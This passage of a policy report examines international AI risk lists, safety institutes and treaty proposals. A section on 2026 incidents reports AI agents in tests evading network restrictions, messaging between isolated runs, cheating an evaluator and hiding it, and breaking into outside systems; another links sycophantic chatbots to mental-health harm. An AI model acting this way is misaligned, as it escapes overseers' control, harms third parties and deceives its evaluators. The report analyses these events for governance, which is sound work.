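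Thirteen months later the members took "safety" out of the name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. The group is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American governments had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes the network's new focus as the science that underpins evaluation. The members have since met in Seoul to continue work on a shared guide to best practice, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

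Good practice for reporting uncertainty, or for checking that a model hasn't cheated, applies to any hazard, so members can cooperate on it without first agreeing on a list of dangers. This could make lock-in less likely.

A measurement network will naturally work on what its members can measure. The British institute has open-sourced Inspect, its testing toolkit. In May 2026 it announced an agreement with the Australian institute to collaborate on best practice and share findings, and in June it announced that it was releasing parts of the research stack behind its evaluations. Smaller institutes would be sensible to use British tools instead of writing their own. If they do, Britain's choice of what to test will shape theirs without any treaty.

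### Which came first

The order of events in 2023 suggests that the Bletchley Declaration did not produce the British agenda. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the institute, came out in September, two months before the summit. It already gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of threats that better models could increase. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government chose to focus on misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, and on loss of control. British officials wrote the agenda for the diplomats, so some resemblance between the declaration and the institute's first tests is to be expected.

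The taskforce's choice of advisers also points to a common cause. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, published by the trade association techUK, lists the director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. They served with Yoshua Bengio and with Paul Christiano, who ran a research centre on whether AI systems will do what people intend. The security officials knew about weapons and hacking, and the researchers worried about controlling AI. A board with as many labour economists and discrimination lawyers would probably have produced a different first progress report.

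But *Frontier AI Regulation* had already named weapons, cyberattack, disinformation and evasion of control in July 2023, before the taskforce wrote its list. The advisers did not have to invent the categories, and the existing list may have made them easier to choose. A single country's history cannot cleanly separate the effects of the list, the advisers' expertise and the severity of the threats, because all three pointed to the same categories.

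The 2025 changes are more informative because the official lists changed while the technology and most of the expertise stayed roughly the same. The new UK list removed bias, and the institute's research agenda has no bias domain. The agenda still covers human influence and societal resilience, although the government's press release had not mentioned them. A list seems to affect an institute's work much more when it forbids a subject than when it merely omits one, as long as the institute has money and able staff who want to study that subject. The American center has neither the budget nor stable leadership, and the named risks account for more of its visible work. This reading is tentative because it rests on two cases, one of them in considerable disorder.

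AI Security Institute staff say they are mobilising more than £15 million for outside research. When the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, introduced its Challenge Fund, he gave resistance to misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems as examples of what the fund would support, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Both are old categories, so university researchers who want the money also have a reason to describe their work in those terms.

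### Reasons for a narrow focus

The British institute gives three considerations for choosing a subject. The risk should be able to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI should make it considerably worse, and a government body should be best placed to work on solutions. Bias in hiring software arguably fails the second, just as it failed a similar test in the EU's definition of systemic risk. Universities can also study hiring bias, but they can't easily test whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, because the correct answers are secret or dangerous to publish. Before the Bletchley summit, the government also pointed out that the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on other harms.

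Some outsiders want a similar focus with far more money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much stronger American body with "a clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks" and a role coordinating crisis response. A limited mandate makes sense, because a center with $10 million would be spread thin trying to cover everything from bioweapons to biased loan decisions.

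Birtwistle's complaint is that the institute can leave bias to others only if someone else takes it up. Kyle could point to a competition and some work on assurance, but neither involves testing the newest models before release, which is the institute's job. The institute also studies economic instability and emotional bonds with chatbots, so it has evidently decided that some social harms are serious enough to work on.

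The British institute's list of large-scale risks to monitor includes changes in the labour market, which critics of a security focus might not expect. The American center's mandate does not mention them. Neither institute makes military use of AI a priority. British researchers work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the American center works with the Department of Defense, but none of the British domains covers what a country's own armed forces do with AI. Institutes that rely on defence scientists for expertise are badly placed to investigate the defence organisations that provide it.

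Rights harms are hard for institutes to test for, for technical as well as political reasons. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers usually decide whether a risk is acceptable by setting capability thresholds, which suit risks that show up in a model's performance. Risks to fundamental rights often don't show up there, because they depend on who uses the system and on whom. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, while others see serious difficulties in expressing such harms in risk-management terms. A government that wanted its institute to test for them would first have to fund research on methods.

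### Demanding evidence

Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" belongs to a wider argument about evidence-based AI policy. There is a good case for insisting on evidence, because regulating every conceivable harm will burden companies needlessly, and reproducible findings are harder for a lobbyist or a minister to dismiss. Kyle likewise wanted the institute to build "a scientific basis of evidence" for policymakers. The objection is that evidence is easier to get for some dangers than for others, and the difference may have nothing to do with how bad they are.

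Suppose officials think that each of two dangers has a 20% chance of being real. If the first is real, the test for it would detect it 80% of the time. If the second is real, the test for it would detect it only 10% of the time. Neither test raises false alarms. If officials act only on demonstrated risks, they have a 16% chance of acting on the first danger (0.2 × 0.8) and a 2% chance of acting on the second (0.2 × 0.1), even though they thought the two equally likely.

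If both tests find nothing, the probability that the first danger is real falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. The probability for the second falls only to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%, which is close to where it started. A rule that requires a demonstration treats both results as an absence of evidence, even though officials have learned almost nothing from the second.

Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that finding few open problems in an area of their survey does not mean the area is in good order, because researchers may understand it too little to say what is wrong.

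The British government doesn't consistently require documented harm before putting a risk on its institute's agenda. If it did, bias would have stayed on the agenda, since the interim International Scientific Report of 2024 listed biased decisions among the harms that general-purpose AI can cause and loss of control among those that could emerge. Kyle defended work on loss of control as a precaution, telling Parliament that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks" but could not risk ignoring them. The government therefore accepts thin evidence when the possible harm is extreme. That principle is defensible, but it provides little reason to work on slower harms that are neither extreme nor easy to measure.

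The choice of evaluation method can also exclude a risk without debate. On 24 November 2026 the American center opened NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains by using a model. The British institute measures it by comparing what bad actors could do with a model to what they could do with existing tools such as an internet search. The method works for any hazard with a malicious user, whether the harm comes from a virus or a forged invoice. It can't measure the risk that banks' trading models all sell at once, because that risk involves no malicious user. A treaty that made uplift studies its standard form of evidence would struggle to cover accidents and slow social harms, even if its list of risks was open-ended.

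## Which recent harms did the lists catch, and which did they miss?

Governments drew up their first shared list of AI dangers at Bletchley in November 2023. Three years is long enough to check some of their guesses, and seven recent harms make a reasonable test. Two were on the lists from the start, one was listed in name only, and four were missing or were added late.

The first warnings in the table come from policy papers, official texts and scientific assessments published since 2023. People had worried about some of these harms long before, so the delays are minimums. Deepfakes got their name in 2017 from a Reddit user who posted fake pornography, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. A formal response here means a binding act by a public authority, such as a new legal duty or a compulsory request for information. Where there has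 been none, the delay runs to early December 2026.

| Harm | First warning | Did the texts of the time name it? | Did a residual clause cover it? | First formal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run cyberattacks | May 2023 | Yes | Not needed | US executive order, October 2023 | 5 months |
| Help with biological weapons | May 2023 | Yes | Not needed | US executive order, October 2023 | 5 months |
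| Agents reaching outside systems during tests | July 2023, as evasion of human control | Yes, as loss of control, but few duties applied before release | Disputed | EU information requests, August 2026 | 37 months |
| Sexual deepfake tools | May 2024, as fake content that harms individuals | Only as an example in the EU Code of July 2025 | Barely, since most such tools are outside the Code's scope | AI Act amendment, July 2026 | 26 months, or 31 until it applied |
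| Psychological harm from chatbots | October 2025 | Only as "public mental health", an example in the Code | Possibly, on a loose reading | None specific to it in the EU or internationally | 14 months so far |
| Automated AI research | October 2023, as models that train other models | Yes at first, later only under loss of control | Partly | None of its own | 38 months so far |
| Concentration of power and gradual loss of human influence | May 2024, as market concentration | Only as an example in the Code | Possibly | None | 31 months so far |

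The five-month responses were weaker than they look. President Trump revoked the executive order after fifteen months, and the EU's duties for the most capable models began only in August 2025. For about half a year in between, neither the US nor the EU had a binding rule in force on the two dangers that every expert list included.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks are the harm the lists caught most clearly. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that criminals had used AI systems to assist cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The 2023 papers described this kind of misuse, in which a person directs the attack and a model helps.

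Evidence of attacks that AI systems run themselves came the same summer. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in September, reports that agents OpenAI was testing compromised parts of another company's systems without a human directing the individual steps. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence refers to models "enabling" attacks and to lower barriers for malicious actors, so its drafters mostly had human attackers in mind. The category still covers this incident, though no criminal was involved, because the definition also includes any large increase in the impact of offensive operations.

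Because the lists named this risk early, by 2026 there were tests, thresholds and staff for it, and companies had begun to restrict who could use their models' advanced hacking abilities. Biometric Update describes schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic that verify users' identity, monitor them and can withdraw access. It also describes a much blunter control from June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

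The record on biological weapons is less clear. Studies collected by the International AI Safety Report in 2025 gave reasons for concern, and developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out the danger. But The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that in July 2026 the UN panel had documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks, while it still described biological threats as something people could exploit AI for.

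A few years without a biological attack are weak evidence about how much danger AI models pose. Suppose officials in 2023 thought it equally likely that models would or wouldn't give real help to a bioterrorist, and that if they did, the chance of an attack within three years was 10%. Three years without an attack should lower their estimate that models give real help from 50% to about 47%. Safeguards make the evidence harder to interpret, because there would be no attack whether they worked or weren't needed. The lists caught this risk in the sense that developers now test for it, but nobody can yet say whether the danger was as large as its place on every list implies.

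### Agents that left their test environments

Several incidents in 2026 at least resembled loss of control. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

Other cases came to light over the following weeks. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health-statistics site, though a review found it had not reached sensitive personal data. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad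 provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that agents had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents.

All of the known break-ins happened during testing, where the law was weakest. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some experts conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. A Commission official told Euronews, whose report Hardwareluxx summarises, that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That reading is sensible, but it gives the Commission authority only after the kind of accident the Commission is supposed to prevent. A laboratory whose agents were as capable and as poorly contained, but hadn't yet escaped, would still be exempt.

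The Commission first learned of the break-ins because the companies volunteered the information. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office did not name the recipients. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received questions on these subjects because the Commission considered their voluntary accounts insufficient.

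Reporting duties are uncertain too. OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the company filed none about another security incident, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

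A year before the break-ins, Samwald and colleagues had already put almost every element of them into the EU Code's list of risk sources: evading human oversight, colluding with other AI systems, acting without regard to legal duties, and inadequate infrastructure security. The Code's glossary lists AI models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees. Its preamble says that companies should manage risk during development as well as after release, and signatories must run lighter evaluations at intervals throughout a model's life. But the Code is voluntary, and it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market.

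The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI regards the events as more than a security lapse. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its experts write that stopping the incident "is no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control". They give no probability for a severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long expected three conditions to lead to such a loss: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present.

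In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel put the event in the wrong category. They say the agents did what they were built to do, since their developers gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules unenforced, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. They see the event as an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight, and think the right remedy is to hold the company liable. They also warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intentions.

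The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In its press release, the panel calls it the "default interpretation" that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and the brief describes words such as "cheat" as shorthand. The main dispute is whether better containment would have been enough. Tucker and colleagues have the stronger case about this incident, since competent isolation would probably have stopped it. But the panel is concerned with agents that understand their safeguards and plan around them, which makes its case stronger for later incidents. A treaty's drafters needn't settle the argument, but they should notice that the label affects the remedy. An inspector looking for loss of control would test the model, while one looking for negligence would want to see the company's security budget and network logs.

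### How the EU banned sexual deepfake tools

Legislators have since fixed only one of the four misses, sexual deepfakes. The EU Code of July 2025 listed abusive images as one example among many of harmful content. Under its glossary, the items that follow "including" are a required minimum, so a signatory must at least consider child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent when it lists possible risks. It can then decide that these risks aren't systemic because weaker models produce such images too. The Code wouldn't cover most specialised "nudification" apps at all, because it applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

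Article 5 of the AI Act separately lists banned practices for AI systems of any size. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, added two entries to that list. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes. A general image generator therefore stays legal if its safeguards are adequate. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the law firm William Fry, suggests that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of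 worldwide turnover. The ban has no compute threshold and does not require proof that the harm is specific to frontier models.

The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its deadlines, and legislators later added the bans. Parliament adopted its first set of amendments on 26 March 2026 and the final text on 16 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, eight months after the proposal.

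Several things made this speed possible:

- A suitable bill was already under way, and it had a hard deadline. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August, and many companies and governments wanted them postponed. The Omnibus took effect with six days to spare.
- The Act requires a regular review of Article 5, and legislators cited that requirement in the recitals, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).
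- No single government or party could block the law. Two political groups tabled fourteen further amendments before the final vote, and Parliament adopted none of them.
- The harm needed no forecasting. It had identifiable victims, and the drafters could take their definition of child abuse material from a directive of 2011.

A treaty could share some of these advantages. Its parties could schedule reviews, borrow existing definitions and bundle a new risk with something that reluctant states want. Majority voting is the hardest to reproduce. An EU regulation binds all 27 member states, including those that voted against it, while an amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention needs every party's acceptance. If a treaty had thirty parties and each independently had a 90% chance of accepting an amendment within two years, the chance that all thirty would do so is about 4%.

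The EU precedent is also narrow, since the Code's four specified risks and the 10^25 threshold did not change that year. Legislators moved quickly on a harm that voters could see and almost nobody would defend. Adding a contested technical danger to a list of risks that companies must test for would be much harder.

### Chatbots and mental health

The UN panel has linked sycophantic chatbots to severe mental health incidents. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, told reporters it had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That gives the claim some weight, though a link does not prove cause. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and some of them will be in crisis whatever a chatbot tells them, so counting incidents can't show how many of these people would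 have been safe without a chatbot.

No international text lists this as a named risk, not even the Paris Call, which came four months after the panel's report. The AI Act already bans systems that cause significant harm by using manipulative techniques or exploiting vulnerable people. That ban might cover the worst companion apps, but probably not a chatbot that is merely too agreeable. Some countries and American states have also passed their own rules for companion apps.

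A better list would have helped most in this case, because developers could have run the tests before the harm occurred. They can measure whether a model agrees with a user's delusions over a long conversation without the secret information that tests on nerve agents can require. The British institute's research on emotional bonds with chatbots shows that public bodies can also study the subject.

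Drafters also had the best excuse for missing the harm from companion apps. The apps reached tens of millions of people within a few years, and the harm was difficult to see until they had. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* says the panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which evidence may arrive too late for the decisions that needed it. Collingridge had described the same problem with cars.

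### Automated AI research

Automated AI research lost its own entry while the EU Code was in draft, but the final Code still covers it in two places. It is listed as a capability that might be a source of risk, and the definition of loss of control mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models".

Developers have treated the subject as more important than that. Five of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 listed automated AI research or AI self-improvement as a separate risk. The worry has grown since. According to The Straits Times, the UN panel reported in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, and it expects self-improving AI to become more embedded in the economy over time. Much of AI research is programming, where agents are progressing fast.

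Treating the risk as part of loss of control made sense if the worry was a model that improves itself against its developers' wishes, but it makes less sense if the worry is the pace of progress. Suppose a company automates most of its research while its staff remain in charge, and training efficiency improves twice as fast. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimated, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 25 months. At twice the pace, a ninefold yearly gain, it would take less than 13. The regulator would have half as long to react, even though the company had not lost control of its models.

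If automated research had kept its own category, the AI Office would also now be receiving regular forecasts of it from the companies best placed to make them. The Code requires companies to estimate, for each risk that has danger levels, when they expect a model to exceed the highest level their models have reached so far. Without a separate category, companies can choose whether to mention automated research in their forecasts for loss of control.

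### Concentrated power and gradual loss of influence

Ressa summed up the panel's findings: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." Diplomats have written a good deal about control and very little about the concentration of power. The panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Companies in the two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Most other governments lack the expertise to assess these models, so they depend on systems they can't build or inspect.

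The EU Code includes concentration of power among its examples for companies to consider, but a developer is badly placed to assess the danger of its own success. It could pass every test for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and manipulation and become more dominant as a result. Competition law is another way to limit this power. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before its AI enforcement began. Competition authorities can deal with prices and market access, but they have no mandate to stop a government from using AI to entrench itself, which is part of what the panel means by "authoritarian capture".

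Responsibility for a gradual loss of human influence is even harder to assign. In this scenario, people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until they can no longer steer the outcome. For example, a country's ministries, courts and banks might all come to rely on AI advice that is usually better than their own. Each could switch its system off on any day, but none could manage without it because their staff would have forgotten how to do the work.

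This looks like a loss of control in the everyday sense, but it falls outside the official definitions. The EU Code refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", and the UN panel's definition concerns "an autonomous AI system". In the imagined country, every model follows its instructions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report comes closest to covering the problem, in its section on risks to human autonomy. No government requires anyone to watch for it, and it isn't obvious who would do so, since the evidence would be spread across thousands of organisations.

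### Were the categories wrong, or only broad?

None of the seven cases shows that a listed danger was imaginary, and the category names have mostly held up. The failures were usually in the rules or definitions under those names. For example, the rules on loss of control applied too late in a model's life, and the definition of manipulation required a strategy, which an over-agreeable chatbot doesn't have.

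Broad category names can cover new events if officials interpret them generously. The Code leaves room for this, since its preamble says signatories should read unclear parts of Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. When the Commission announced its enforcement team in July 2026, it gave the four specified risks as examples of systemic risk and added a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights", according to the Associated Press. The Code's chairs had made that subject optional sixteen months earlier. The press statement doesn't amend the Code, but it suggests that the AI Office may favor a broad reading.

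Broad risk categories are much easier to apply after a harm than before it. Once agents had broken into Hugging Face, officials could readily call the event loss of control, cyber offence or both. To prevent the break-in, someone at OpenAI would have had to read the same categories, imagine agents escaping from a security test and pay for stronger containment. Broad categories rarely prompt that kind of work because they don't specify which precautions to take, so they are more useful for investigating and punishing harms than for preventing them.

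Interpreting the categories generously is also a problem for companies, which can face large fines and are entitled to know in advance what the law requires. It has already been unclear which incidents OpenAI had to report. If regulators broaden a category whenever something alarming happens, developers will reasonably ask for a list of what it includes, and that list will also have gaps.

### Judging the lists with hindsight

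Hindsight makes some warnings seem obvious and some wording seem to fit. "Public mental health" now reads like a reference to chatbots, but in July 2025 it was one of about a dozen examples in the Code's appendix, alongside the environment, privacy and non-human welfare. Three of those twelve match harms the table marks as missed: mental health, concentration of power and illegal content. Picking three of the twelve at random for the compulsory list would have produced exactly these about once in 220 attempts. The other nine are reasonable concerns too, and some may look just as obvious by 2029.

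The choice of cases also biases the results. All seven are harms that journalists, scientists or officials have noticed. The table can't include harms that build up unnoticed, such as doctors slowly losing their skill at diagnosis, so the lists' true record is probably worse than it looks. It also can't count harms that were prevented, which may make the biological entries look weaker than they are.

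A fairer check uses a list written before the events. The interim International Scientific Report of May 2024 had thirteen headings. Five of the seven cases fit one of them fairly easily: cyberattack, biological weapons, the escaped agents, sexual deepfakes and, at least in its economic form, concentration of power. Automated research fit loosely under loss of control. Only the psychological harm from chatbots had no natural place.

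The longer list scored well, but it gave less guidance on what mattered most. It gave copyright and the environment their own headings beside loss of control, so a regulator with a small staff would have had to decide which to leave for later. The four-item lists made that decision in advance. Judging by these three years, they put the right risks first for testing but made too little provision for anything else.

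## What is the case for a short closed list?

A short list of dangers may be the best that rival governments will sign, even if it makes little provision for dangers it doesn't name. Supporters argue that states can cooperate against a few catastrophes while competing over everything else, and that a treaty on four dangers protects people better than a comprehensive one that never comes into force. The strictest version is a closed list, where the text creates no duty or power over any danger it doesn't name. Two proposals from 2026 come close to this, one for an international agreement and one for American law.

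### Four risks for a global compact

In July 2026 Sundeep Waslekar, president of a think tank in Mumbai, presented Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) in Geneva. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would leave most AI regulation to national governments and "focus narrowly on the most severe risk categories". ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, lists four:

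- cyber capabilities that could automate large attacks, with particular concern about AI in early-warning and decision-support systems for nuclear weapons
- help with developing biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

These closely match the EU Code's four specified risks, except that the nuclear risk comes from armed forces' own warning systems instead of a terrorist's bomb. A warning system could mistake a sensor fault for an attack with no hacker involved, so "cyber" is a poor label for this danger. Still, its inclusion shows that a short list can cover military uses, which governments have kept out of the summit declarations.

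At the launch, Waslekar said that countries could agree on 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as the threshold for high-risk models, on common testing standards, and on a register of dangerous incidents. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a model would also need capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art, and governments would review the compute figure as algorithms improve. Negotiators would have to narrow the range, because an inspector needs to know whether a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is covered.

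Strategic Foresight Group also wants countries that import AI to use their buying power, through certification, procurement rules and insurance obligations. It reasons that only a few states host the leading developers, while open models and cloud services reach markets far beyond them. Using buying power this way makes the list less closed than it looks, since an importer such as Brazil could presumably refuse a model for a reason the compact doesn't mention. But the group also wants countries to align their risk classifications, which would push importers back towards the four risks on the list.

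### Three triggers in an American bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

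Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the damage and casualty levels mirror California's AI laws. The court would have wide discretion. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

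The bill's other duties are broader. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk".

A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented proposals from a June 2026 policy framework, which gives the reasons for a short list. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) chose biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development because it judged that frontier AI could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm through each of them in the near term. It expected that the list might need adjusting, and it wanted an agency to review every year which developers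 the rules covered. It also wanted procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against "overbroad discretion".

The draft's power to suspend covers less than the framework's list. Its triggers omit chemical weapons and automated research, though Hashim credits the bill with other provisions on automated research. Under the reported wording, a model that taught a terrorist to make a nerve agent could endanger hundreds of people without meeting any of the three conditions. Most official lists since 2023 include chemical weapons, so a focus on the gravest dangers does not easily explain the omission.

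### Agreement needs a short list

Each category in a treaty gives every government another reason to refuse. Suppose ten states are negotiating, and each has a 97% chance of accepting any given category, with every decision independent of the others. All ten would then accept a treaty with four categories about 30% of the time, and one with thirteen categories about 2% of the time. Real negotiators trade concessions, so these numbers exaggerate the difference, but a short list is still easier to agree on.

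The talks between the United States and China fit this reasoning. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. He defined the subject by who obtains a model rather than by what the model can do. On that definition, the protocol would cover a criminal group that used a model to design a pathogen, but not AI agents that escaped from a laboratory on their own or anything either government did with AI.

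However, signatories can most easily agree on dangers that none of them expects to cause. In the expert survey behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the five most severe harms expected by 2030 included competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power. Leading states and companies are the most likely source of both, and neither is on Waslekar's list. The experts' estimates are a poor guide to which four risks to choose, though, because they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nothing changed, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

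A short list may therefore be the most that Washington and Beijing will accept, but this diplomatic argument gives no reason to think that the omitted dangers are smaller than the listed ones.

### Can inspectors verify only named harms?

Auditors can more easily confirm that a company ran a named test than that it searched for risks in an open-ended way, and treaty inspectors would have the same difficulty. On this argument, an open list would create duties that no inspector could check, and governments would either ignore those duties or use them to harass one another.

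However, inspectors can also check companies' conduct. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Many governments already favour such rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that state bills and international approaches repeatedly require the same measures, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments. An auditor can check whether a company carried out a risk assessment, regardless of which dangers the assessment covered.

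Inspectors can check equipment too, and a draft treaty against superintelligence relies mainly on this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft bans training above a compute limit and puts large groups of chips under monitoring. It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors can check measurable quantities instead of a developer's aim, which they can't observe.

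This treaty would also cover a model that the four-risk compact would miss. The hypothetical protein model from the start of this report took 10^24 FLOP to train, exactly the draft treaty's limit. Its developer would have to report the training run in advance and hand over the training code, and inspectors could pause the run if they saw worrying capabilities. Waslekar's compact names biological weapons, but its compute threshold is at least a hundred times higher, so nobody would examine the model.

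Other proposals also define their subject without listing causes of harm. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a protocol that sorts AI by level of risk and prohibits extreme-risk systems until developers have sufficient safety measures. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first.

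| Proposal | Subject | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Global compact, July 2026 | Four named risks | Above 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, with exceptional capabilities |
| US–China protocol, as Bessent described it in May 2026 | Terrorists and rogue actors obtaining models | The most advanced models |
| Anthropic's draft bill, power to suspend | Three named causes, above a damage or casualty level | Frontier models |
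| Draft superintelligence treaty | AI able to destroy humanity | Training banned above 10^24 FLOP and reported from 10^22 |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed protocol | Levels of risk | Any AI system, sorted by level |

The superintelligence treaty is as narrow in purpose as any of these, but it is narrow because it names one outcome and a few measurable activities. The need for verification is a reason to keep the list of things to measure short, and a treaty can do that without a closed list of harms.

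### Limits on power

Governments can misuse emergency powers, and a closed list limits their opportunities to do so. Anthropic had reason to worry about such misuse, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it, so outsiders could not see what officials expected of developers.

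Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the leaked bill is weaker than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. But he accepts that cutting back rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers might make sense if one doesn't trust the executive branch, since a president who disliked a company could abuse those powers most easily. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in the newsletter thezvi, gives a harsher reading, that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Both readings could be right. States have a similar fear of international bodies, which is why Waslekar wants the compact's thresholds to serve only the four risks.

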